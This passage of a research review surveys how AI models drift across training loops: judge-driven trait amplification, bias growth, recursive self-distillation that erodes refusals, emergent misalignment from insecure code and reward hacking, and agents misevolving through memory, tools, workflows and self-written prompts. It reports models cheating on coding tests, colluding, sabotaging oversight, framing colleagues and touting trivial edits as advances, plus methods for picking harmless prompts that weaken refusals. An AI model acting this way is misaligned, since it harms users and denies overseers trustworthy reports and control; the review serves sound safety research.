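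Amplification usually disappeared when the team repeated the successful chat-answer runs with new random seeds. It recurred in only 43 of 170 repeats that used the same first model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. When the team also retrained the first model, it recurred in only one of 170. This second figure understates how often amplification occurs, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait properly. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 training examples could raise the first model's score from about 5% to 40%, so a small change in training could leave nothing to amplify.

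The trait decays because each new copy of the original model learns it imperfectly from a limited number of examples, and the next copy learns from that copy's answers. In the breeder's terms, heritability is below 1. Larger datasets make the copying more accurate, which would explain why traits stayed level with them.

### Why preference pairs had a different effect

In the main DPO experiments, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected answers came from the original. Roe and colleagues meant this to represent users who consistently prefer newer models. No judge assessed the individual answers, but if the latest model was more superstitious than the original, the pairing still usually selected the more superstitious answers.

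DPO can also make a trait more common than it is in the preferred answers. Suppose 40% of the preferred answers mention luck, compared with 10% of the rejected ones. A model that imitated the preferred answers perfectly would mention luck 40% of the time. DPO instead rewards the model for making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, which can push the rate above 40%.

Growth also occurred when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the original model. In early cycles, models two cycles apart scored almost the same, so a difference too small for the test to detect may be enough to determine the direction of change.

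Restarting helped because it kept the increases from accumulating. If one cycle of DPO adds 8 points to a trait, six consecutive cycles add roughly 48. Restarting from the original model before each cycle discards the previous increase, so the total stays at about 8. The later preferred answers might contain somewhat more of the trait, but that had little effect in these experiments. With restarts, the trait kept growing only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and that growth stopped after the second cycle.

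The growth came from combining a consistent preference with training that continued from the previous model. Continued training was not enough by itself, since it produced no growth when the training data was documents. Roe and colleagues therefore recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. However, *Echo Chamber* found that restarts led to smaller gains in mathematics.

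It is less clear whether restarts would stop a judge from changing a model's values. In a loop like the one in *Value dynamics*, the judge has already shifted each round's data toward the answers it prefers. A fresh copy of the original model that learned those answers well would shift just as far, and the judge would then start the next round from that copy's answers. Roe and colleagues did not test this case, and their restarts worked partly because each cycle of training had a limited effect.

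The two sets of experiments agree more than their main results suggest. A trait mostly persists or decays when nothing selects for it, and shifts when something consistently does. That selection may come from a judge, from users or from how a developer builds the preference pairs.

### Growth at the cost of coherence

Amplified models often wrote badly. In the most extreme luck runs, the judge gave nearly the maximum trait score to answers that were mostly lucky emojis. Models that had become hopeless repeated apologies. Roe and colleagues call this poor writing a natural deterrent, since developers are unlikely to release a model that writes only emojis.

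Flattery was a worrying exception, because some of the amplified models still wrote fluent, if repetitive, praise while endorsing plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. Continued DPO also kept coherence scores fairly high, although sentences became much shorter. A team that checked only whether answers made sense might well release such a model. The traits most likely to get past such a check are those that users reward, and the paper's examples of traits to watch are exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging.

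### Biases that grew without a judge

Earlier work found steadier growth in bias. In *Bias Amplification* (2024), Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model wrote a synthetic version of each article, the next model was trained on those versions, and the process continued for ten generations.

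A classifier labelled 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning before this training. Training on the balanced set of real articles raised that to 53.7%, and the share peaked at 67.6% in the sixth generation of training on synthetic articles. One article about Donald Trump's immigration policy gradually lost its criticism, and by the fourth generation it praised Trump as "a man of action".

Some of the selection may have come from how GPT-2 generated its articles. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, which usually means always choosing the most likely next word. If a model gives "illegal" a 60% probability and "undocumented" 40%, this method produces "illegal" every time, and the next model learns from text in which "undocumented" never appears. The method systematically favours the model's existing tendencies, even though no judge is involved.

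Text quality also fell sharply, and the later articles were largely incoherent. The classifier had learned from real journalism, so its labels for repetitive, broken text are less reliable. But bias also grew in a second experiment, where quality held up. GPT-2 began with only centrist articles, and the researchers put 10% of the real articles back into each round. The centrist share rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The real articles could not correct this bias because they were all centrist.

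Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found that gender bias grew in a newer but still very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 short biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies that it had partly or wholly written. Their main measure is the gap between how often the model recognises men's professions and how often it recognises women's. For example, the gap is larger if the model identifies female nurses more reliably than male nurses.

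In one method, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens. The gap rose from 13.18 to 19.38 over five rounds when each round continued from the last model. With restarts, it rose less steadily and ended at 17.92. In the other method, the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples. The gap then ended higher with restarts (18.90) than with continued training (13.45), the opposite of what we would expect if restarting always kept the gap smaller.

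The low final gap with continued training was not a success. The model's score on a general multiple-choice test had fallen to 24.6%, about what guessing would give, so the model may have lost its biases along with much of its ability. Its gap had also risen to 18.82 before falling back.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear, but their evidence is mixed. In the run that reached 19.38, the general test score also fell, from 42.1% to 32.1%. The model got better at predicting its training text, but in later rounds it had written much of that text itself, so the improvement is weak evidence that it wasn't collapsing.

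Sampling settings may again have contributed. The team used a temperature of 0.9, which makes likely words slightly more likely. A word with a 60% probability against a single alternative appears about 61% of the time at this setting. If each new model copied those frequencies perfectly, the word would appear about 67% of the time after five rounds.

The origin of the trait may also explain why these biases grew when most of the traits that Roe and colleagues studied did not. They had added their traits to models that barely showed them, so every restart pulled the model back towards not having the trait. GPT-2 and Qwen already had their biases before the loop began, so a restart brings those biases back. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that follows an added trait and an original one through the same loop. It also doesn't explain every case of growth without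 a judge, since the self-distillation experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues amplified compliance with harmful requests that the model had mostly refused before.

### Small models and short loops

The evidence for the formula comes from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, two traits and one kind of training, in which the model imitates the answers the judge keeps. *Value dynamics* did not test DPO or reinforcement learning. DPO can push a trait past its level in the preferred answers, so the rule that a model moves to the average of the kept answers may not hold for DPO. Roe and colleagues used models with up to 70 billion parameters, but with small datasets and single-turn conversations.

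Larger training runs could make selection more effective. In the experiments without a judge, more data helped models keep a trait from one cycle to the next. If the same holds with a judge, there would be less of the decay that might otherwise offset the judge's influence. But companies usually mix a model's own answers with a lot of other data, which should weaken the effect of any one judge.

Short loops also make slow changes hard to detect. With a spread of 0.2 and an agreement of 0.03, a trait would rise by 0.006 per round. The total rise would be 0.024 after four rounds, far less than the formula's typical error for a single round, but 0.30 after 50 rounds if spread and agreement stayed the same. Similarly, a trait that gained two points per cycle would not pass the 15-point test for amplification until the eighth cycle.

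## Drift that nothing in the loop selects for

The spread-times-agreement formula predicts that a trait will not change if the judge's choices are unrelated to it, but experiments have found exceptions. Training in a loop with no judge can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and rewarding one narrow fault, such as cheating on coding tests, can cause misbehaviour unrelated to code.

### Side effects of a reward for something else

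Some side effects result from ordinary selection, even though they appear not to. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested a particular option. They then measured sycophancy on separate questions by how far a wrong hint shifted the model towards the suggested answer.

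Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models whose training hints had been right 10% or 25% of the time, or that had trained without hints. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so copying a hint beats guessing only if the hint is right more often than that. The reward did not depend on whether a model used the hint, but answers that copied the more accurate hints were correct more often, so training made copying more common.

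Soubki and colleagues describe this with the Price equation, a more general relative of the breeder's equation. For a trait that can be scored from the answer alone, it is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's trait score, ω is the factor by which a training step multiplied that answer's probability, and ΔT is the change in the average trait. The final change in sycophancy calculated from the equation was accurate to within 0.033. However, ω comes from comparing the model before and after the step, so the equation can only account for a change after it has happened. The equation holds for any training, including training with no reward, and it doesn't explain why some answers became more likely.

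### A model that teaches itself

A cue of a few words in a prompt can change how a model answers. Self-distillation trains the model to answer that way without the cue. The teacher is the model with the cue in its context, and the student is the same model without it. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions token by token. Developers use this to build instructions or feedback into a model's weights. In recursive self-distillation, the updated student, with the cue added to its context, becomes the next teacher.

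Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two versions. In the off-policy version, the teacher reads a prompt x and a cue f and writes an answer y. Training then reduces this quantity, summed over the tokens i of the answer:

L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, f, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

The first π is the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the answer so far, and the second is the student's. L is zero when the two match. Each training step holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, because otherwise the model could also reduce L by learning to ignore the cue. In the on-policy version, the student writes the answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for it. Neither version scores, ranks or discards answers.

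The researchers trained Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B on 20 harmful requests, all of which the original models had refused or answered safely. The cues included "Excellent" and "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a prompt did not make the original models more compliant, and sometimes made them less so.

Off-policy training with the cue "Excellent" raised both models' compliance above 90% on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe questions. On-policy training raised it less, to 47–57%. The cue "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. Only the control cue, "Do not help with my request", caused no such rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the effect progressive misalignment.

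### How harmless the ingredients can be

The harmful requests in the training set turned out not to be essential. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance after off-policy training with "Excellent":

| Training prompts | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 26% |
| 20 harmful | 97% | 94% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 72% | 90% |
| Selected harmless prompts only | 83% | 70% |

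In preliminary tests, randomly chosen harmless prompts alone did not cause the effect. To find harmless prompts that did, the team estimated how much training on each one would raise the model's probability of complying with harmful requests, and kept those with the highest estimates. A filter that looks for dangerous content would let all of these prompts through.

The same estimates don't reliably identify safe training prompts. When the team trained on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest estimates, Qwen3's compliance fell slightly, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% with off-policy training and 47% with on-policy training. This seems to conflict with the preliminary finding about random prompts, since prompts chosen for low risk should be safer than random ones. Harmless prompts may be less safe for Phi-4 than the early tests suggested.

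Compliance also somewhat overstates harm. SORRY-Bench measures whether a model complied, while a second test, StrongREJECT, measures how harmful the answer is. After off-policy training on the selected harmless prompts, StrongREJECT scores were only 24% for Qwen3 and 21% for Phi-4, up from about 11% and 4%, so many of the newly compliant answers may have contained little dangerous content. With harmful training prompts, scores on both tests rose sharply.

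In a more realistic experiment, another language model played a user and gave feedback in place of the fixed cue. It was instructed to be positive and to accept refusals, and it praised Qwen3's early refusals. Compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. The simulated user would praise a harmful answer as readily as a refusal, so it was not acting as a judge. A real user who objected to the first harmful answer might have halted the drift, but the team did not test that.

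Larger models drifted further. Across six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). Smaller models complied more often to begin with, so their compliance had less room to rise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that larger models respond more strongly to a cue, so the student has more to learn from the teacher.

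### Why the teacher has to keep changing

Two control experiments show that the recursion matters. In one, the team fine-tuned the original models on the first teacher's 20 safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. In the other, they ran the full self-distillation procedure but kept the original model as the teacher throughout, and compliance did not rise. The cue also matters, because without one the teacher and student are identical, so L is zero and the student learns nothing.

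A made-up example shows how a cue and a changing teacher can work together. Suppose a certain phrase opens 1% of a model's answers, and the cue multiplies the odds of that phrase by 1.5. If every student learns perfectly and the cue always has the same effect, the phrase becomes this common:

| Round | Plain training on own answers | Fixed teacher with cue | Changing teacher with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
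| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 15 | 1% | 1.5% | 82% |

In plain training, the target is what the model already does, so only sampling noise and imperfect learning can change its behavior. A fixed teacher sets a target slightly beyond that behavior, and the student stops changing when it reaches the target. A changing teacher applies the cue to a model that has already absorbed the cue's earlier effects, so the target keeps moving away.

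This would explain why Roe and colleagues found that traits mostly hold steady or fade under plain training on a model's own outputs. It also fits a result from *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which followed a trait through ten generations of models that learned from their predecessors' number sequences. The share of answers showing the trait fell from 56% to 21%, although its trace inside the model faded more slowly.

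The example is incomplete, though, because "Excellent" did not make the original models more compliant. The phrase in the table therefore can't simply be the start of a harmful answer, and something else must change first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of an answer's opening tokens, and that recursion amplifies the change until the model stops refusing. The trained models did differ from the originals mainly in the first few tokens, which fits earlier research suggesting that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins.

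This evidence is correlational. A stronger test would keep the opening tokens close to the original model's and check whether the drift disappeared. The conjecture also doesn't explain why a shift in the opening so often ends in compliance. The proposed explanation for the control cue, that it pushes probability towards refusals that were already likely, is plausible but also untested.

Refusals may be easier to lose than to gain. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made student models more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Self-Jailbreaking* describes models that, after training on mathematics or code, invented innocent reasons to comply. If most disturbances weaken refusals, a cue can make a model more compliant even when nothing in the cue favours compliance.

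One theory also predicts drift without any cue. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats each model as a learner that passes its language on to the next, and argues that repeated self-training amplifies the biases a model started with. A strong underlying bias towards answering requests could then override refusal. Testing this would require repeatedly retraining a model on fresh answers written without a cue, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not do.

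Self-distillation can also strengthen refusals if the teacher is more likely to refuse than the student. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (*Adversarial Self-Distillation*, 2026) gave the teacher a plain harmful request and the student the same request with an attack designed to bypass its safeguards. The student learned to refuse even after beginning to comply, and attacks succeeded less often than against the best existing defences. The direction of drift depends on how the extra context changes the teacher's behaviour, and the "Excellent" example shows that the context's wording does not reliably predict this.

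### From one narrow fault to broad misbehaviour

Training can also spread a fault far beyond the task in which the model learned it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. When they then asked it a set of questions unrelated to coding, 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example by being hostile to humans or giving malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers. For GPT-4.1, the rate after training was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

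Models trained on the same flawed code did not become broadly misaligned if the user in each example had asked for insecure code, say for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues infer that models generalize from the apparent intent behind the answers, so a model that learns to slip flaws into code for an unsuspecting user also learns to act like someone who would do that.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Both main tests of progressive misalignment consist of harmful requests, so they mostly measure lost refusals. It remains unknown whether those models would also deceive or threaten people in ordinary conversation, so "misalignment" may be too broad a term for what the experiments measured. *Not All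 Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) provides a benchmark that could help check this. It scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately from refusals and compares each harmful training set with a harmless counterpart.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues resembles one round of self-distillation with a malicious instruction. They told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the numbers. The trained model gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training data. Training on numbers that GPT-4o had produced with no instruction, or when told to be helpful, had almost no effect.

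The "evil" model often produced numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, and the student might have picked up the misalignment from those associations. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test, in which the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model already misaligned by training on insecure code. The researchers deleted every sequence that contained any of 34 suspect numbers, and training on the remaining sequences could still make a student misaligned. In recursive self-distillation, by contrast, the first teacher is safe, so it has no misalignment to pass on.

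### When the narrow fault is cheating

In a training loop, the narrow fault could come from the critic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for bad advice in one area, such as health or car maintenance. The model became misaligned in other areas too, but not when it was rewarded for accurate answers. A reward is a single number per answer and carries far less information than written examples, so the researchers take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to reach through training, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

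Cheating on coding tests is a more likely accident. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model had to exploit the checking program to pass. The prompts described the available exploits. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their average scores across runs ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 on ten measures of misalignment, one of which was whether a model would frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that never learned to cheat showed no comparable increase.

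The grader could not have selected for this, because it scored only code, and no candidate solution could reveal a willingness to frame a colleague. Soubki and colleagues propose hitchhiking as a possible route to emergent misalignment, but in their arithmetic experiment hitchhiking relied on a correlation visible among the training answers. Here the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour must come largely from how the model generalises. A team that measured agreement only on the coding tasks would have had no warning of the wider misbehaviour.

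Jose and Stastny broke the link between cheating and misalignment with inoculation prompting, which here meant stating in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model cheated just as much but ended up about as well aligned as models that had never cheated. They also tried teaching the model the same idea beforehand, through about 56,000 synthetic documents. It then spoke approvingly of reward hacking when questioned, but after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55.

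Reward hacking does not always lead to broader misalignment. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after reward hacking on real coding tasks, although deception and sabotage of oversight increased. Other attempts with open models have reliably produced cheating, but only weak and inconsistent misalignment, or none. Jose and Stastny also mention an earlier replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Reward hacking does sometimes lead to broader misalignment, but nobody can yet predict which models and training tasks will produce it.

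The best evidence about the mechanism comes from studying the models' internal activity. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning and found an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a similar result for a small group of internal directions that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to an untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

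These interventions provide stronger evidence than exists for the opening-token account of progressive misalignment, because researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. They show what inside the tested models produces the broad misbehaviour, but researchers still disagree about why narrow training activates it.

The effect can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues used fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But if the critic in a loop kept rewarding the fault, the misalignment might return in later rounds.

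## Drift through memory and self-written instructions

An agent that edits its own notes, tools or instructions can drift even if nobody updates its weights. Deleting what it has added should restore the original agent, so this drift is easier to undo than a change in the weights, provided someone notices it.

### How a useful note becomes a bad habit

Suppose a customer complains to a shop's service agent about a broken kettle. The agent gives a refund, and the customer leaves a five-star rating. The agent saves a short record: complaint, refund, five stars. A month later, another customer complains that a kettle is the wrong shade of blue. The agent searches its memory for similar cases, finds the record and offers a refund. The record left out the fact that the first kettle was refunded because it was broken, and the shop's rule that only faulty goods qualify.

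The record is accurate. Customers give high ratings when they get their money back, so a longer memory would only make the correlation clearer. But the ratings don't reflect what refunds cost the shop. Each refund also adds a success to the memory, which makes the agent more likely to find one the next time it searches.

### Four routes to misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call harmful, unintended change in a self-improving agent "misevolution". They looked for it in an agent's memory, tools, workflow and underlying model. Only the last involves changing weights.

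A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software bugs for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies that had helped. Without these notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, so it had probably been following the notes too closely. But coding text in the context can change how a model responds regardless of what the text recommends, which may explain some of the drop. Comparing the notes with unrelated coding text of the same length would help to test this.

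Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, acted on the record of past success, against someone's real interests, in more than 60% of cases. No model did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the cases test whether an agent will follow a misleading record, but not how often it would create one.

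In a longer simulation that tested the whole loop, an agent built on Qwen2.5-72B handled customer service for 100 rounds and answered ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed about as safe as at the start until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Memory can cause abrupt changes because a single new record can affect every similar request that follows. However, the simulation gives little idea of how often such sudden declines happen, because it used only ten test queries.

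Changes to a model's weights were more gradual. In Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and learns by solving them, the share of safe answers to harmful requests declined steadily over 200 training steps. Another agent, which learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures, stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. Later safety training raised one Absolute Zero model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

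**Tools.** Eight models each received 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and the agent could write a tool for it. The second was similar but riskier, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a file path pointing to system files. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. Sometimes the tool had a security flaw, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks.

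An agent can write insecure code on its first task, so part of that figure reflects ordinary bad programming. Reusing a tool adds risk, because a tool that is adequate for one job can be unsafe for the next. One agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in ages and postcodes, which can also identify people.

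Agents were even worse at checking other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, making 371 samples. The most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of them. When the prompt asked it to assess safety first, it rejected 69%.

The optimiser AFlow ran for 20 rounds to improve the sequence of steps that an agent used to write code. The best workflow generated three solutions, then combined them or chose among them. With this workflow, the agent refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, down from 36.3%, even though the steps looked harmless.

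The researchers found that the final step sometimes preferred a more detailed solution that was also more harmful. A workflow can therefore make an agent less safe even if each attempt is as safe as before. A simple calculation suggests how large this effect could be. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the final step always preferred a program to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did, or about 5% of the time (0.363³). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts at the same request tend to agree.

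### When experience outweighs training

A developer might hope to prevent such changes by training the right preferences into the model before deployment. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether those preferences survive when an agent's later experience rewards something else.

In their first experiment, a model could solve math problems directly, at a cost of 0.2 units, or with a coding tool, at a cost of 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The team trained two versions of Qwen3-4B to use the tool appropriately, one with DPO and one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Each model then saw up to five rounds of easy problems, with its past choices and rewards in the prompt, before it was given hard ones. The model's weights stayed fixed during these rounds.

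| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

Skipping the tool on easy problems made sense. The tool costs an extra 0.5 units, so on an easy problem using it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 42 percentage points (0.5/1.2). On a hard problem, a gain of more than 10 points is enough (0.5/5.0). The models carried the habit over to hard problems, where it no longer made sense, much as the shop's agent did with refunds.

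The paper describes a "tipping" process, but tool use mostly declined over several rounds rather than all at once. Tool use is also a weak proxy for a value, since solving a problem without a tool breaks no rule.

Habits can spread between agents too. In a second experiment, eight copies of a model chose whether to collude. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded, but if too few did, the colluders lost 20% and everyone else's capital stayed the same. Colluding was therefore profitable on average whenever the chance of success was above one half. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and how it had turned out.

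The researchers had trained some versions of Qwen3-8B not to collude. When success required four colluders, GRPO training cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. But when success required only two or four, early successes led more agents to join, and collusion rose over the three rounds. When it required six or eight, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In one game with the GRPO-trained model, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. Two that had not colluded at first switched to colluding after seeing how many others had taken part.

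Colluding in that game meant sharing information, and Han and colleagues also call it cooperating, so the model may not have classed it as breaking a rule. Agents might be slower to copy behaviour they identified as wrong.

Training protected better against drift in a third experiment, where two groups of agents bargained over a number for six rounds, one assigned to raise it and the other to lower it. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals against their assigned roles, while a version of Qwen3-4B trained with DPO rarely did so in any round. This result conflicts with the paper's general conclusion that current training offers limited protection. One possible reason for the difference is that collusion was clearly profitable once others joined in, whereas abandoning a role in the bargaining brought at most a better feedback score.

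### Comparing evolving agents with unchanged copies

If an agent behaves worse after building up a memory, the memory may be the cause, or the change may be ordinary variation between attempts. To tell these causes apart, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each evolving agent with a copy that cannot change itself.

The agents act as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendars, finances and health records fill 89 files. Each of 48 sequences begins with five ordinary tasks. The evolving agent receives feedback on these and can change one part of itself: its instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools. The researchers then block further changes and give both agents five safety tests, all of which an agent can complete without acting unsafely. For example, an assistant might learn to combine calendar, email and insurance records when preparing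 for a medical appointment. A later test might check whether it reveals the same details to the user's employer.

Das and colleagues tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna with their weights fixed. The evolving agents completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for their unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the copies failed none.

That contrast exaggerates the effect because the researchers searched for it. An automated process rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the evolving agent would fail and its copy would pass. The results for all the versions tried are more informative. In 3,435 attempts each, the evolving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%). Only the evolving agent failed in 514 pairs and only the copy in 242, so chance accounts for many individual failures. Even the difference of eight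 percentage points may be larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the tests were rewritten to make the evolving agents fail.

Among the 720 selected tests, agents failed most often after changing their tools (55.8%), compared with 38.8% after changing their instructions and 37.1% after changing their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, instead of by default. Others added rules containing words such as "always", and these rules then took priority over the safety guidance already in their instructions. Agents that changed their memory often lost the information about when or where a fact applied.

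Kimi K2.5's written reasoning also changed. The share of reasoning traces that kept an unsupported claim rose from 43.3% in the unchanged copies to 69.6% in the evolving agents, and the share that overrode a safety boundary rose from 20.8% to 39.2%. But an agent can reason harmlessly and still run a tool with a dangerous default. A monitor that read the reasoning prevented about 90% of harmful outputs after changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% after changes to tools.

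### Models that rewrite their own prompts

The agents in these experiments mostly learned from feedback on their performance. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, nobody scored the results. Six models each began with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation). A model could draft a new prompt, test it by talking to a copy of itself, and either adopt it or declare convergence, meaning further changes would not help. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

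Each model did nine runs. In three it could do whatever it liked, in three it had to make itself happier, and in three it had to make itself better, with "better" left for it to define. Across all 54 runs, convergence depended mainly on the model:

| Model | Runs in which it declared convergence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 |
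| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 |

The two Claude models usually stopped within a few versions, while one GPT-4o run reached version 101 without stopping. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 72% of its own drafts, and GPT-4o rejected 4%. Some models described trivial edits as major advances. Grok-4 once added "health literacy" to a list and called the result "a genuine step forward".

The task also affected how often models declared convergence. They did so in 15 of 18 runs when they had no goal, but in only 7 of 18 when they had to improve themselves. Declaring convergence means only that the model judged that its prompt needed no more changes. A model could stop early with a bad prompt, or it might keep rewriting a good one without doing any harm.

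Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs, usually from the first version onwards. No model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. The researcher asked five of the models about their values without any rewriting. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's, so these values probably came from the models' original training rather than the rewriting loop.

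The prompts still changed in other ways. Some runs dropped whole groups of value words, and models told to make themselves happier largely stopped mentioning the user. On average, 99% of prompts mentioned the user in the self-improvement runs, compared with 31% in the happiness runs. In one happiness run, GPT-4o had removed every reference to being an AI by the tenth version. Counting only words about honesty, clarity and curiosity would have missed the loss of references to the user and to being an AI.

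In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) let models edit the documents that set out their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people from harm more diligently, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above the interests of the company that made it. These edits are encouraging evidence about what models write when they have the choice, but they don't show how the models behave.

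### Why stable wording does not prove stable behaviour

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* includes a partial check on behaviour, based on a sample of changes from the self-improvement runs. For each change, the model answered one of its own earlier test questions twice, once with the old prompt and once with the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then chose the better answer without being told which prompt had produced it. It was given each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

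| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1's stated values stayed the same, but by its own judgment its answers got worse more often than they got better. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to pick the shorter, more concrete answers from the older prompts. With GPT-4o, about 30% of the distinct words in each new prompt were not in the previous one, yet the judge never consistently picked the answers from either prompt. A prompt's wording can therefore change a great deal with little visible effect on the answers.

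However, GPT-4o's result may reflect poor judging. Its choice changed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, while a judge choosing at random between two equally good answers would do that only about half the time. GPT-4o seems to have strongly preferred one position, which could have hidden real differences between the answers.

The comparisons also can't rule out a slow change in values, because each prompt was compared only with the previous one. And the judge was choosing the better answer, which may not be the more honest one. A test of honesty would give the first and last versions the same held-out prompts, including some where a false answer would please the user, and have an independent judge score both.

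None of the models seemed aware that their tests might be unreliable. In 631 notes explaining why they had adopted a change or stopped, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance.

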